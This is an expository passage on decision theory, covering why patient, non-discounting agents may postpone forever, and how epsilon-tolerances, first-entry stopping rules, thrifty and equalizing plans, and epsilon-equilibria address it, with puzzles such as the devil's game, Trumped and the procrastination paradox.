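# Epsilon-optimal plans and stopping rules for patient agents with limited means

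## Why an agent that does not discount may wait forever

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a charity or a computer program, ought to choose between options that differ in value and may have uncertain results. The standard advice is to take the option with the highest expected value, which is the average value of its possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. A finite list of options always has a best one, or several that tie, but an infinite list may have none, because each option may be followed by a better one.

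Questions of timing easily produce such lists. Optimal stopping is the part of the theory that deals with when to act, for instance when to sell a house or call off a search. Usually the agent has some reason to stop waiting, because prices fall, waiting costs money, or the agent discounts, meaning that it values a gain less the later the gain comes. A patient maximizer maximizes expected total value without discounting, so it lacks that last reason. If an offer keeps improving, it can wait forever and end up with nothing.

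### The button problem

The simplest example of the problem is a button that the agent can press once, at step 0 or any later step. Pressing later gives a higher payoff, and never pressing gives zero. Two payoff curves are enough for most purposes. On the bounded curve, pressing at step t gives 1 − 2^(−t), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. On the linear curve, pressing at step t gives t, which grows without limit.

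| Step at which the agent presses | Bounded curve | Linear curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.96875 | 5 |
| 10 | about 0.99902 | 10 |
| 20 | about 0.999999 | 20 |
| never | 0 | 0 |

Waiting from step t to step t + 1 adds 2^(−(t+1)) to the payoff on the bounded curve and exactly 1 on the linear curve. Both amounts are positive however large t is, so pressing at any step is worse than pressing at the next. An agent that waits at every step for this reason never presses and gets 0, and no payoff in the table is lower.

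An agent that discounts usually presses eventually. Suppose it multiplies the value of a payoff by 0.9 for each step of delay. On the linear curve, a press at step t is then worth t × 0.9^t at the start, which peaks at steps 9 and 10 (they tie). On the bounded curve, the value peaks at step 3. The agent presses in both cases only because these payoffs eventually grow more slowly than the discount shrinks them. If the payoff doubled at every step, an agent with the same discount would wait forever too.

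A plan specifies what the agent will do at every step, whatever happens along the way, and its value is its expected payoff. A stopping rule specifies at each step whether to stop, based on what the agent has seen so far. The button agent learns nothing new as it waits, so its plan is just a step number, "never", or a lottery over these. The supremum is the least number that no plan's value exceeds. On the bounded curve the supremum is 1, and no plan attains it. On the linear curve no finite number bounds the plans' values, so the supremum is taken to be infinity.

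A plan is epsilon-optimal if its expected value lies within epsilon of the supremum, where epsilon is the agent's tolerance, the shortfall it accepts. With a tolerance of 0.01 on the bounded curve, pressing at step 7 qualifies (it yields about 0.992), but pressing at step 6 does not (about 0.984). On the linear curve, no fixed pressing time qualifies, because every one falls infinitely short of the supremum.

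Lotteries complicate the linear curve a little. Suppose an agent presses at step 2 with probability 1/2, at step 4 with probability 1/4, at step 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. It will press at some finite step with probability 1, yet its expected payoff is 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which is infinite. In a narrow sense, this plan attains the supremum. But the same lottery with every press moved one step later pays 1 more whatever the draw, so it is hard to call the original plan best. Lotteries change nothing on the bounded curve, because an average of payoffs below 1 is also below 1.

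An agent that maximizes promised value may wait forever. The promised value of a situation is the supremum of what the agent can still obtain from it. On the bounded curve, an agent that has not yet pressed has a promised value of 1 at every step. Pressing at step t yields only 1 − 2^(−t), while waiting keeps the promised value at 1, so the agent waits and faces the same comparison at the next step. Each of these waits is a deferral, a choice to wait when the agent could collect its payoff. An agent that defers at every step never presses and collects 0. A cruder agent, which only checks whether pressing at the next step would yield more than pressing now, also never presses, because the payoff increases at every step.

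### Wine, the devil and a charitable trust

Philosophers had versions of this puzzle by the 1980s. The shortest, from a 1983 article by John Pollock in the journal *Noûs*, asks when the owner of a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves forever, should drink it. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* reprints the puzzle.

Edward Gracely published a more elaborate version in *Analysis* in 1988. In Futility Closet's account, *The Devil’s Game* (2012), a Ms. C is in hell, and the devil lets her play one game of chance. If she wins, she can go to heaven, and if she loses, she stays in hell forever. Her chance of winning is 1/2 today, 2/3 tomorrow, and n/(n + 1) on day n. On day 365 it is 365/366, or about 0.997268, and waiting one more day would add only about 0.000007. But because the joy at stake is infinite, even that small increase has infinite value, while one more day of torment is presumably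 finite. Waiting another day therefore always seems worth it. Gracely called waiting forever self-defeating, since the only reason to wait was to get out.

That argument relies heavily, perhaps too heavily, on infinite values. If heaven forever counts as plus infinity and hell forever as minus infinity, then playing on any day has an expected value of plus infinity added to minus infinity, which is undefined, so the days cannot be compared. The puzzle also arises without infinite values. In *Gambling with the devil*, Bertram (2003) passed on a variant he had heard over dinner. On day t the devil tosses a fair coin t times, and a single head is enough for release. The chance of release is then 1 − 2^(−t). For someone who cares only about that chance, this is the button problem on the bounded curve.

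Bertram's readers gave answers ranging from tossing at once to waiting thirty days, with four or five days in between. One reader, Nicholas Weininger, pointed out that much depends on how bad an eternity in hell is in total. If the prisoner gets used to it, so that each day is a fixed fraction less bad than the day before, the total is finite and there is a best day to toss. If each day is 1 per cent less bad than the last, the best day is the sixth.

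*When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?* (Landesman 1995) gives a more practical example of altruists who face an endless series of better options. Money in a trust compounds and human needs persist, so in Landesman's setup a later closing date always means more help, but a trust that never pays out helps nobody. The benefit of waiting grows faster here than in the linear case. A fund that grows at 5 per cent a year doubles about every fourteen years, and even a trustee who discounted future help at 3 per cent a year would do better to wait.

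*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) begins with a puzzle called "Trumped". Donald Trump arrives in Purgatory, and God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends one day in Hell. A day in Heaven is as pleasant as a day in Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. At the end of his day in Hell, God offers him the same deal again, with the two new days in Heaven added to the two he has already earned. He accepts every time, and so he spends eternity in Hell. If he stopped after n deals, he would have spent n days in Hell and earned 2n days in Heaven, a net gain of n. This is the linear curve, except that never stopping is much worse than 0. People have also told the puzzle about an AI that aims to make paperclips but keeps finding better ways to gather resources and never makes one.

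### No best plan, and no press

No best plan exists here, and an agent that chooses step by step ends up with the worst plan, but either of these can be true without the other.

The lack of a best plan does not by itself lead an agent to a bad outcome. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine that God lets someone live for any finite time they name. If the value of a life rises with its length towards a ceiling, a very large number is a sensible request because it comes very close to the ceiling. If value rises in a straight line, Arntzenius and colleagues can only rank the requests, with two years better than one, three better than two, and so on. The person has to pick some number without a decisive reason for it, but they have no reason in either case to ask for no years at all.

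Pollock later came to a similar view from another direction. In *Against Optimality*, he defines an optimal plan as one that no alternative beats in expected value, and argues that agents in the real world can almost never have one. His example is an office robot that has to deliver a document to one of two offices. Delivering to office 1 is slightly better. Delivering to office 2 and then recharging the battery is better still, and delivering to office 1 and then recharging is better than that. Since the robot can keep adding useful errands to either plan, every plan has a superior rival. Pollock concludes that searching for optimal plans must be the wrong aim, since it would be absurd for the robot to adopt no plan. His plans improve by getting longer rather than by starting later, but the point also applies to the button, where many options are good even though none is best.

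The agent ends up with nothing only if it is also free to revise its plan. If it irrevocably commits at the start to pressing at step 20, it collects about 0.999999 on the bounded curve. The plan's only shortcoming is that waiting until step 21 would have paid slightly more. Without the commitment, the agent reaches step 20, sees that step 21 pays more, and postpones pressing. It does the same at every later step, so it never presses and collects nothing.

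The case for waiting also assumes that the agent will press later, because waiting is better than pressing only if it does. An agent that knew it would never press later ought to press now. Ignoring this condition is the fault that Arntzenius and colleagues find in "Trumped", where the man weighs each deal without asking which later deals he will accept.

An agent at the button still waits forever if it expects its later choices to be good ones. At step t, it expects at least the reward for pressing at step t + 1, since that option will be open. That reward is larger than the reward for pressing at step t, so the agent waits. The same reasoning holds at every later step, so the agent never presses, and its expectation of good later choices was false from the start. An agent at the button therefore cannot both predict its later choices correctly and take the better action at every step.

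Philosophers disagree about whether the agent is to blame for this. Arntzenius and colleagues discuss a harder puzzle, Satan's Apple, in which an apple is divided into infinitely many pieces. They conclude that some agents come to ruin without making a single irrational choice, because they cannot bind themselves. They reject the idea that a sequence of choices could be irrational when each choice in it is rational, arguing that people only ever face particular decisions at particular times. *Deciding and time* (2014) extends their analysis to Gracely's puzzle, distinguishes choosing a day once and for all from choosing afresh each day, and argues that the reasoning that leads to endless postponement is invalid.

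A footnote by Arntzenius and colleagues describes the opposite combination, in which a best plan exists but the agent still gets nothing. Fred must say "0" or "1" on each of infinitely many occasions, and he wins a big prize if he says "1" infinitely often. Saying "1" every time is a best plan. But no single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent on each occasion, and he happens to say "0" every time. They conclude that if Fred could have formed the intention at the start to keep saying "1", and this would have made winning more likely, he was irrational not to form it. If he couldn't have formed it, he made no irrational decision.

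Fred can lose only when actions tie. Wherever a best plan exists, its next action preserves the full promised value, so another action can at most equal it. A tie-breaking rule would therefore prevent his loss. It would not help the agent at the button, because for that agent waiting is strictly better at every step.

### Three ways of being bounded

Actual agents do not maximize perfectly, and their limits might make them press. An agent might accept any plan that is epsilon-optimal, where epsilon is its tolerance. It might satisfice, accepting the first option that reaches a set aspiration level instead of seeking the best. Or its computation might be limited, so that it looks only a fixed number of steps ahead or can remember only a limited amount.

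For each of these limits, we need to know whether it forces the agent to press, and by which step. Merely permitting the agent to press is not enough, because a limit can permit pressing at many different steps. A tolerance of 0.01 on the bounded curve makes pressing at step 7 acceptable, but it also makes pressing at step 8 or step 8,000 acceptable, so the agent still has no reason to press at step 7.

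## Stopping within epsilon of the best attainable value

A tolerance can make the agent press the button if the agent is also told to stop at the first step where the payoff is within epsilon of the promised value. If the payoffs meet one main condition, an agent that follows this rule stops after finitely many steps with probability 1, and its plan is epsilon-optimal. This central result of optimal stopping covers both random payoffs and known ones, like those of the button.

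### The first-entry rule

The theory began in statistics in the 1940s with Abraham Wald, who studied when a statistician collecting observations one at a time has enough to decide a question. Thomas Ferguson tells the later history in his lecture notes, *Optimal Stopping and Applications*. Snell studied stopping apart from statistics in *Applications of martingale system theorems* (1952). Interest grew quickly in the 1960s after two papers by Chow and Robbins, one of them *On optimal stopping rules* (1963). They later summarized this work with David Siegmund in the book *Great Expectations* (1971).

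In Ferguson's setup, observations arrive one at a time. The agent knows their probability distribution but not their values. After each observation, it can continue or stop and take a payoff that may depend on everything it has seen. The payoff for never stopping depends on the problem. It is minus infinity for someone who pays a fee for every offer on a house, and 0 for the button.

Write Y_n for the payoff from stopping at step n. The promised value S_n is the supremum, over all rules that stop at step n or later, of the expected payoff given what the agent has seen by step n. The first-entry rule with tolerance epsilon is then:

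stop at the first n for which Y_n ≥ S_n − epsilon.

The name refers to the set of situations in which stopping is good enough. The agent stops when it first enters that set.

The main condition is that the expected supremum of the payoffs, E[sup Y_n], is finite. This is the average payoff of a prophet who sees the whole sequence in advance and always takes the largest payoff. The bounded curve meets the condition because no payoff reaches 1. Two smaller conditions are that each single payoff has a finite expected value, and that never stopping pays no more than the level the payoffs keep approaching in the long run (their limit superior). Without the last condition, the agent could be right never to stop, as it would be if never pressing the button paid 2.

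Under these conditions, for every epsilon greater than 0, the first-entry rule stops at a finite step with probability 1, and its expected payoff is at least S_0 − epsilon.

The tolerance has to be positive. With epsilon at 0, the rule waits until the payoff equals the promised value. The rule is a best plan if that is certain to happen; otherwise, no plan that is certain to stop is best. On the bounded curve, the payoff never reaches the promised value, so an agent with no tolerance waits forever, while an agent with a tolerance of one in a billion presses at step 30.

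Whenever the supremum of attainable values is finite, some plan comes within epsilon of it, so an epsilon-optimal plan exists. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2017) point this out in *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs*, a paper mainly about how much memory a strategy needs. They study decision problems with infinitely many states, where the aim is to make some event as likely as possible. They distinguish situations where some strategy wins with probability 1 from situations where strategies come arbitrarily close to 1 but none reaches it. Bertram's prisoner, who needs a single head from t tosses, can make his release as likely as he wants but never certain. The theorem adds a rule that the agent can apply at each step and a guarantee that an agent following it will eventually stop.

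### Why the rule works

The proof is short when the payoffs are known. If M is their supremum, then M − epsilon is not an upper bound, so some payoff exceeds it, and the agent stops at the first payoff within epsilon of M. The promised value remains M until then, because it could fall only after the agent passed up a payoff of M, and the agent would have stopped at that payoff.

With random payoffs, the promised value changes as the agent learns, so the proof tracks its average. At each step, the promised value is the larger of the payoff from stopping now and the expected promised value at the next step. While the agent waits under this rule, the payoff is more than epsilon below the promised value, so the promised value must equal the expected promised value at the next step. Waiting therefore leaves the average promised value unchanged. When the agent stops, the payoff is at most epsilon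 below the promised value at that step, so the average payoff is at most epsilon below the promised value at the start.

The proof must also show that the agent does stop. No rule can do better than the prophet, so the promised value at step n is at most the agent's best estimate, at step n, of the largest payoff still ahead. As observations accumulate, that estimate approaches the actual value, so eventually a payoff comes within epsilon of the promised value and the agent stops. Both halves of the proof need the main condition. If the prophet's average is infinite, the estimates need not converge, and a statement about averages that holds at every fixed step may fail at the random step when the agent stops.

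The rule also applies to random payoffs, such as offers for a house. Suppose each offer is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, each costs the seller 0.02 to obtain, and the seller cannot return to a rejected offer. The best plan is to accept the first offer of at least 0.8. Below that level, the average improvement from waiting for a better offer exceeds the average cost of waiting.

| Seller accepts the first offer of at least | Average number of offers | Average price minus costs |
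|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.795 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.75 |

Leaving aside costs already paid, the seller can always expect 0.8 from waiting. With a tolerance of 0.05, the first-entry rule therefore accepts any offer of 0.75 or more. This lowers the seller's expected payoff by only 0.005, because most offers that pass the lower threshold are well above it. A seller who accepted any offer of 0.6 or more would use up the whole tolerance and still have an epsilon-optimal plan. So with random payoffs, the actual shortfall may be much smaller than the theorem's bound of epsilon, and the first-entry rule can wait longer than the tolerance requires.

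The costs in this example can add up without limit if the seller is unlucky. The main condition still holds because it limits only how good the payoffs can be.

### How long the wait can be

The theorem guarantees a finite wait but does not give its length. The next table gives the step at which the first-entry rule presses on three payoff curves. All three start at 0 and rise towards 1 without reaching it.

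| Payoff for pressing at step t | Tolerance 0.1 | Tolerance 0.01 | Tolerance 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 2^(−t), the bounded curve | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 1 − 1/(t + 1) | 9 | 99 | 999 |
| 1 − 1/ln(t + e) | 22,024 | about e^100, or 2.7 × 10^43 | about e^1000, or 2 × 10^434 |

Halving the tolerance adds about one step to the wait on the bounded curve, roughly doubles the wait on the second curve, and roughly squares the number of steps on the logarithmic curve. If each step takes a second, an agent with a tolerance of 0.01 on the logarithmic curve waits more than 10^25 times the present age of the universe before pressing, so in practice nobody could tell it apart from an agent that never presses.

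Curves can rise even more slowly. For any tolerance epsilon below 1 and any step N, some curve that rises towards 1 is still more than epsilon short of it at step N. The agent is then still waiting, so no tolerance provides a deadline that holds for every curve.

A further difficulty with random payoffs is that a rule can stop with probability 1 and still take infinitely many steps on average. In one of Ferguson's examples, a player watches repeated tosses of a fair coin and may stop at any time to collect the proportion of heads so far. The player should never stop with that proportion at or below 1/2, since they can wait for it to rise above 1/2. A simple rule is to stop as soon as heads outnumber tails. This happens with probability 1 but takes infinitely many tosses on average, and the average payoff is π/4, or about 0.785. Chow and Robbins found a slightly better rule in 1965, with an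 average payoff above 0.79.

The simple rule takes infinitely many tosses on average. If the average number were finite, the average lead of heads over tails at the end would be zero, because the coin is fair. But the rule always ends with heads ahead by one. The same argument applies to every rule that stops only when heads are ahead, including any best rule.

In this problem a positive tolerance shortens the wait considerably, even though a best plan exists. After many tosses, the proportion of heads moves very little, so the best attainable value can be only slightly above the current proportion or 1/2, whichever is higher. An agent with a tolerance of 0.01 will then stop even if the proportion is slightly below 1/2. The proportion soon gets that close to 1/2 and tends to stay there, so the average number of tosses is finite.

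### What epsilon-optimality leaves open

Unless the agent is also told to stop at the first acceptable step, a tolerance does very little to determine when it stops. On the bounded curve with a tolerance of 0.01, the agent may press at any step from 7 on, or use one of many lotteries to choose when to press.

| Plan on the bounded curve | Expected payoff | Chance of never pressing | Within 0.01 of the supremum? |
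|---|---|---|---|
| Press at step 7 | 0.992 | 0 | yes |
| Press at step 8,000 | just under 1 | 0 | yes |
| Toss a coin, then press at step 6 or at step 20 | 0.992 | 0 | yes |
| Press at step 20 with probability 0.995, otherwise never | 0.995 | 0.005 | yes |
| From step 7 on, press at step n with probability 1/n | 0.998 | 0 | yes |
| From step 7 on, press at step n with probability 1/n² | 0.143 | 6/7 | no |

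The shortfall of a lottery is the average of the shortfalls of its outcomes. An epsilon-optimal plan can therefore include a pressing time that would be too early by itself, such as step 6, if the other outcomes make up for it. It can even include a chance of never pressing. On the bounded curve, any such chance smaller than epsilon is acceptable if the agent otherwise presses late enough.

The last two rows of the table use the randomized rules of *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, which give the probability of stopping at each step if the agent reaches it. The chance of never stopping is the product of the chances of continuing at every step. With stopping probabilities of 1/n from step 7 on, the chance that the agent is still waiting after step n is 6/n. This shrinks to zero, so the agent is certain to stop eventually, but it shrinks so slowly that the average wait is infinite. With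 probabilities of 1/n² from step 7 on, the agent has a 6/7 chance of never stopping, even though it has some chance of stopping at each of those steps.

The bounded curve has no last permitted step either. The "value at time infinity" defined by Engelbert and Engelbert (1979) helps explain why. It is the most that an agent can still expect after an arbitrarily long wait. For known payoffs, if this value is more than epsilon below the supremum, payoffs eventually become too low and there is a last permitted step. If it is less than epsilon below the supremum, there are always later permitted steps. On the bounded curve it is 1, the same as the supremum, so the agent can still stop within epsilon of the supremum however long it has waited.

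With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, however, an agent on the linear curve gets at most about 3.49, and its value at time infinity is 0. With a tolerance of 0.1, it may press at any step from 8 to 12. A patient maximizer on the bounded curve has an earliest permitted step but no latest one, so if it re-plans as it goes, it could keep moving from one permitted step to a later one.

The first-entry rule removes this freedom by requiring the agent to stop at the earliest permitted step. The definition of epsilon-optimality does not favour that step, so the agent needs the rule as well as the tolerance. That step still depends on the size of epsilon.

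### Where the guarantee fails

The linear curve violates the main condition because the prophet's payoff is infinite. The promised value is also infinite at every step, so an agent following the first-entry rule never presses. A larger tolerance doesn't help, because the promised value stays infinite after subtracting any finite amount.

The same defect occurs in a random gamble that might be called triple-or-nothing. A player starts with a stake of 1. Each toss of a fair coin either triples the stake or wipes it out, and the player can stop and keep the stake at any time. Dubins and Sudderth treat stopping problems as gambling problems in which the player has at most one bet to accept or refuse at each fortune, and triple-or-nothing is such a problem.

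| Tosses before stopping | Chance of still having a stake | Stake if so | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 9 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 243 | about 7.6 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 59,049 | about 57.7 |
| 20 | 1/1,048,576 | about 3.5 billion | about 3,325 |
| never stops | 0 | none | 0 |

A plan to stop after n tosses has an expected payoff of 1.5^n, so a player who maximizes expected value always tosses again and loses everything with probability 1. The supremum of the expected payoffs is infinite, so no plan with a finite expected payoff is within epsilon of it.

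Under the first-entry rule, the player here does stop in finite time with probability 1, but only after losing the whole stake. As long as the player has a stake, the promised value is infinite, so the rule requires another toss. Once a toss wipes out the stake, the payoff and the promised value are both 0. The payoff is then within epsilon of the promised value, so the player stops.

As with the linear curve, a lottery over stopping times can have an infinite expected payoff. The player could choose the number of tosses, n, at random in advance, with probability 1/2 × (2/3)^n for each n ≥ 1. Each n then contributes 1/2 to the expected payoff, so the sum is infinite. But the player would leave with nothing three times out of four, and adding one toss to every draw would multiply the contribution of each n by 1.5.

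The first-entry rule can fail even when the supremum is finite. Suppose that a player who has won all of the first n tosses of a fair coin can stop and collect 2^n × n/(n + 1), and that a single loss reduces the payoff to 0 for good. Planning to stop after n tosses is worth n/(n + 1), so the supremum is 1, and a plan to stop after 99 tosses is within 0.01 of it. But after n straight wins, the supremum from that point on is 2^n, and stopping pays 2^n/(n + 1) less than that, a gap that is never below 1. A player who follows the first-entry rule with any tolerance below 1 therefore keeps tossing until a loss and collects 0.

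The rule fails because the prophet's average payoff is infinite. At any fixed step, the average promised value is still 1, as the proof requires, but at later steps it comes from a smaller chance of a larger prize. By the time the rule stops, that prize is gone. The first-entry rule is therefore not epsilon-optimal in this gamble, although epsilon-optimal plans do exist, as they must when the supremum is finite.

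The main condition is sufficient but not necessary. If a toss doubled the stake instead of tripling it, the prophet's average would still be infinite, but stopping after any fixed number of tosses would have an expected payoff of exactly 1. Stopping at once is then an optimal plan, and the first-entry rule gives this plan.

More ordinary problems can break the condition too. A house seller who pays a fixed cost per offer satisfies it when the square of an offer has a finite average, but that average may be infinite if offers are very heavy-tailed. Ferguson and Klass examine this case, where some stopping rules have both infinite expected gains and infinite expected losses, and so have no expected payoff. One response is to consider only rules whose expected gains are finite. Ferguson and Klass object that this seems to rank every such rule, however bad, above any rule whose expected payoff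 doesn't exist. They think comparing the two kinds of rule would require an extension of standard utility theory.

For an agent with unbounded utility, the trouble may go well beyond stopping problems. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, considers an agent that gives some probability to every environment a computer program could generate. If the agent's utility has no upper limit, in a sense that de Blanc makes precise, then every policy has an expected utility that is either infinite or undefined. This is because the agent's probabilities for these environments cannot shrink faster than some computable function, while the utilities of some environments grow faster than any computable function, so infinitely many environments each add at least 1 to the sum. De Blanc admits that it is questionable to assume, as the result does, that the agent's utility depends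 only on what it perceives. If the result applies, such an agent has no finite supremum from which to measure a tolerance.

A ceiling on utility restores the main condition. If the player in triple-or-nothing gets no extra value from winnings above 1,000, the best plan is to stop after six wins, when the stake is 729 and another toss would be worth only 500 on average. If the ceiling is a million, the player should stop after twelve wins, when the stake is 531,441. The chance of winning twelve times in a row is 1 in 4,096.

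## Applying the tolerance once or at every step

An agent at the button with a tolerance of 0.01 may wait forever if it applies the tolerance to each choice separately, because no single decision to wait loses more than 0.01. If it applies the tolerance to whole plans, it has to reject never pressing, which yields 0 when the supremum is 1.

The agent checks a single choice by calculating how much it lowers the value the agent can still obtain. On the bounded curve, pressing at step t lowers that value by 2^(−t), the difference between the promised value of 1 and the payoff. With a tolerance of 0.01, pressing becomes acceptable at step 7. Waiting loses nothing, because the promised value stays at 1. Both choices therefore pass the check from step 7 on, so the agent may press but never has to. A smaller tolerance only makes pressing acceptable later.

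Checking choices separately also lets small losses add up, which is a more familiar drawback. An agent that accepts a loss of 0.01 at every step can lose a promised value of 1 in a hundred steps. It can prevent this by shrinking the tolerance at each step, for instance to 0.005, then 0.0025, and so on, so that the total loss never exceeds 0.01. Shrinking the tolerance doesn't help in the button example, where each wait loses nothing and the total loss is therefore already zero.

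### Thrifty and equalizing plans

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage explained how an agent can avoid losing value at every step and still end up with nothing. *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965) gives two conditions that together make a plan optimal. A plan is thrifty if none of its choices lowers the expected sum of what the agent has collected and what it can still obtain. A plan is equalizing if what the agent can still obtain shrinks to zero on average over time. The lecture notes *Thirfty and equalizing policies* (2023) describe a thrifty plan as one that makes no "immediate, irremediable mistakes" and an equalizing plan as one that leads to situations where "little further rewards can be anticipated".

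A plan is optimal exactly when it is both thrifty and equalizing. Karatzas and Sudderth (2010), in *Two Characterizations of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, describe this result as holding "in great generality". The reason is easy to see when payoffs are never negative and the supremum is finite. At the start, the agent has collected nothing, so the sum of collected and promised value equals the supremum. On average this sum can't rise, because no choice can improve on the best that was attainable. Whenever it falls, a choice has given something up. In the long run, the average amount collected approaches the plan's value, and any promised value that remains is value the agent never collects. Therefore:

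supremum − value of the plan = value given up by choices + promised value never collected.

Neither term on the right can be negative, so the shortfall is zero only if both terms are zero. The table splits the shortfall into these two terms for several plans on the bounded curve.

| Plan on the bounded curve | Given up by choices | Promised but never collected | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
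| Press at step 7 | 0.008 | 0 | 0.008 |
| Press at step 20 | 0.000001 | 0 | 0.000001 |
| Press at step 20 with probability 0.995, otherwise never | 0.000001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| From step 7 on, press at step n with probability 1/n² | 0.0003 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| Never press | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Never pressing the button is thrifty but not equalizing. Any plan that is certain to press is equalizing, but every press gives something up, so the plan isn't thrifty. No plan is both, so there is no best plan for the button. Fred could win his prize by saying "1" infinitely often, but he says "0" every time. His plan is also thrifty, because he can still win after each answer, but it isn't equalizing, because he never wins.

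Dubins and Savage dealt only with optimal plans. Sudderth (1972), in *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies*, added necessary and sufficient conditions for a plan to be epsilon-optimal. A plan is epsilon-optimal when the two terms in the equation above add up to at most epsilon. An agent that checks only single choices controls the first term but ignores the second, which holds nearly all the danger in the button case.

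An agent that discounts can usually ignore the second term as well. If payoffs are bounded, the discount factor shrinks any uncollected value to zero, so every plan is equalizing and the agent only has to be thrifty. The equalizing condition can also hold automatically in other settings, as in the game of control and stopping in *Martingale approach to stochastic differential games of control and stopping* (2008). A patient maximizer has no such guarantee. Karatzas and Sudderth point out that many economic models use a similar pair of conditions. An Euler equation balances each period against the next, and a transversality condition concerns value left in the distant future.

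### Planning again at every step

A tolerance for whole plans rules out waiting forever only if the agent carries out the plan it has checked. Many agents replan as they go, and whether such an agent ever presses depends on the rule it plans by.

| Rule, on the bounded curve | Plan made at step 0 | Plan made at step 1 | Plan made at step 7 | Result of re-planning at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
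| Press at the first step within 0.01 of the promised value | press at step 7 | press at step 7 | press now | presses at step 7 |
| Wait 100 more steps, then press | press at step 100 | press at step 101 | press at step 107 | never presses |
| Press as soon as doing so closes half of the present gap to the supremum | press at step 1 | press at step 2 | press at step 8 | never presses |
| Press now with probability 0.005, otherwise wait and draw again | a lottery | the same lottery, one step later | the same lottery, seven steps later | presses after 199 deferrals on average |

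Suppose an agent always plans to wait 100 more steps before pressing. Its first plan falls short of the supremum by 2^(−100), or about 8 × 10^(−31), and its later plans fall short by even less. But the agent replaces each plan before carrying it out, so it never presses and collects 0. A rolling horizon can fail in the same way if the planned press is always at the end of the horizon.

The agent must close half of the gap as it stands at each step. Pressing now closes none of that gap, and pressing at the next step closes exactly half, so the agent plans to press one step later, however small the gap becomes. In this example, a tolerance set as a share of what the agent could still gain never leads to a press, whereas a fixed tolerance does.

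The first-entry rule still works when the agent re-plans because it compares the payoff from pressing now with the promised value, and neither depends on when the agent began or how often it has planned. The lottery still works for a similar reason, and its expected shortfall from the start is just under 0.01. But the agent has to press when the draw comes up "press", even though drawing again would yield more.

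An agent using the first-entry rule could also lower its tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, it would stop at step 7. If it lowers the tolerance to 0.001 at that point, it has to wait until step 10, and if it then lowers the tolerance to 0.0001, it has to wait until step 14. An agent that does this whenever it is about to press never presses, even though it applies the rule correctly each time. To avoid this, the agent has to keep its tolerance fixed, or at least eventually stop lowering it.

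### Tolerance at the start and at the moment of choice

Game theorists faced a similar choice about when to measure a shortfall. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, while an epsilon-equilibrium allows such gains up to epsilon. Roy Radner used the idea in a 1980 paper on collusion in markets where a few firms compete for a long but finite time. He measured the possible gain from the start of the game.

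Suppose two firms agree to keep prices high for 1,000 periods, and either could gain 5 by undercutting the other in the last period. At the start, that gain averages 0.005 per period over the whole agreement, which a firm with a tolerance of 0.01 would ignore. But when the last period arrives, the firm can gain the full 5 in that one period, which is well above its tolerance.

*Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2003) requires each player's actions to be within epsilon of a best response after every possible history of play, with payoffs measured from the point where the player could deviate. This is stricter than Radner's requirement and implies it. It also rules out waiting forever at the button, because from step 1 on, an agent that will never press can gain at least 0.5 by pressing, far more than a tolerance of 0.01.

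The check on single choices missed this because it compared waiting with the promised value, which assumes that later choices will be good. The contemporaneous check instead uses the value that the agent's own strategy will produce. It also applies to situations that the agent doesn't expect to reach. A plan to press at step 7, and never to press if the agent misses that step, is worth 0.992 at the start. It passes a check made at the start but fails one made at step 8.

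Mailath and colleagues also connect their definition to small errors in the payoffs. If strategies form an equilibrium after every history of a game with slightly different payoffs, they form a contemporaneous epsilon-equilibrium of the original game. On the bounded curve, for instance, we could raise every payoff from step 7 on to 1, a change of less than 0.01. Pressing at step 7 or any later step would then be a best plan, while never pressing would still yield 0.

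With known payoffs and no discounting, the shortfall from pressing at step 7 is the same whether the agent measures it at the start or at step 7. When payoffs depend on chance, the shortfall can be very different at a later step. In the gamble where stopping after n straight wins pays 2^n × n/(n + 1) and a single loss leaves nothing, a plan to stop after 99 tosses is within 0.01 of the supremum at the start. After one win, the plan is 0.02 short of the supremum from that point. After 99 wins, it is short by about 6 × 10^27.

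Myerson and Reny take a position in between in *Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games*. They judge a player's choice by what the player knows at the time but make an exception for a set of sufficiently unlikely signals. In the same gamble, a plan to stop after 999,999 tosses falls short by more than a tolerance of 0.01 only once the player has won fourteen times in a row (a 1 in 16,384 chance). The exception could excuse that plan, but it would do so in exactly the situations where the most money is at stake.

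A check at every step is only as reliable as the agent's forecast of its own behaviour. The agent that always plans to wait 100 more steps would pass the contemporaneous check at each step if it believed its latest plan, but it fails when the check uses its actual behaviour instead.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, formalized this kind of mistaken self-trust in the procrastination paradox. An AI system has to press a button at some point, no matter when, and it acts on what it can prove. If it can prove that its later self will make sure the button gets pressed, it leaves the task to that later self. If it also fully trusts any proof its later self could produce by the same rules, it can reason that the later self will either press the button or have a proof that a still later self will, and conclude that the button will get pressed either way. So it defers, every later self does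 the same, and nobody presses the button. The paradox is a warning against building a reasoner with unlimited trust in its own proofs. A rule to press whenever pressing and waiting seem equally good would help, but a tolerance would not, because each deferral appears to lose nothing.

### Satan's Apple

A tie-breaking rule doesn't help with the button, because waiting is strictly better. An agent with a tolerance of 0.01 should press at step 7, where the tolerance makes the payoff acceptable, but it still prefers to wait because pressing at step 8 yields about 0.004 more.

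Arntzenius and colleagues study this temptation in a case called Satan's Apple. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She can take any finite number without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden. She cares most about staying, and after that she wants as much apple as possible.

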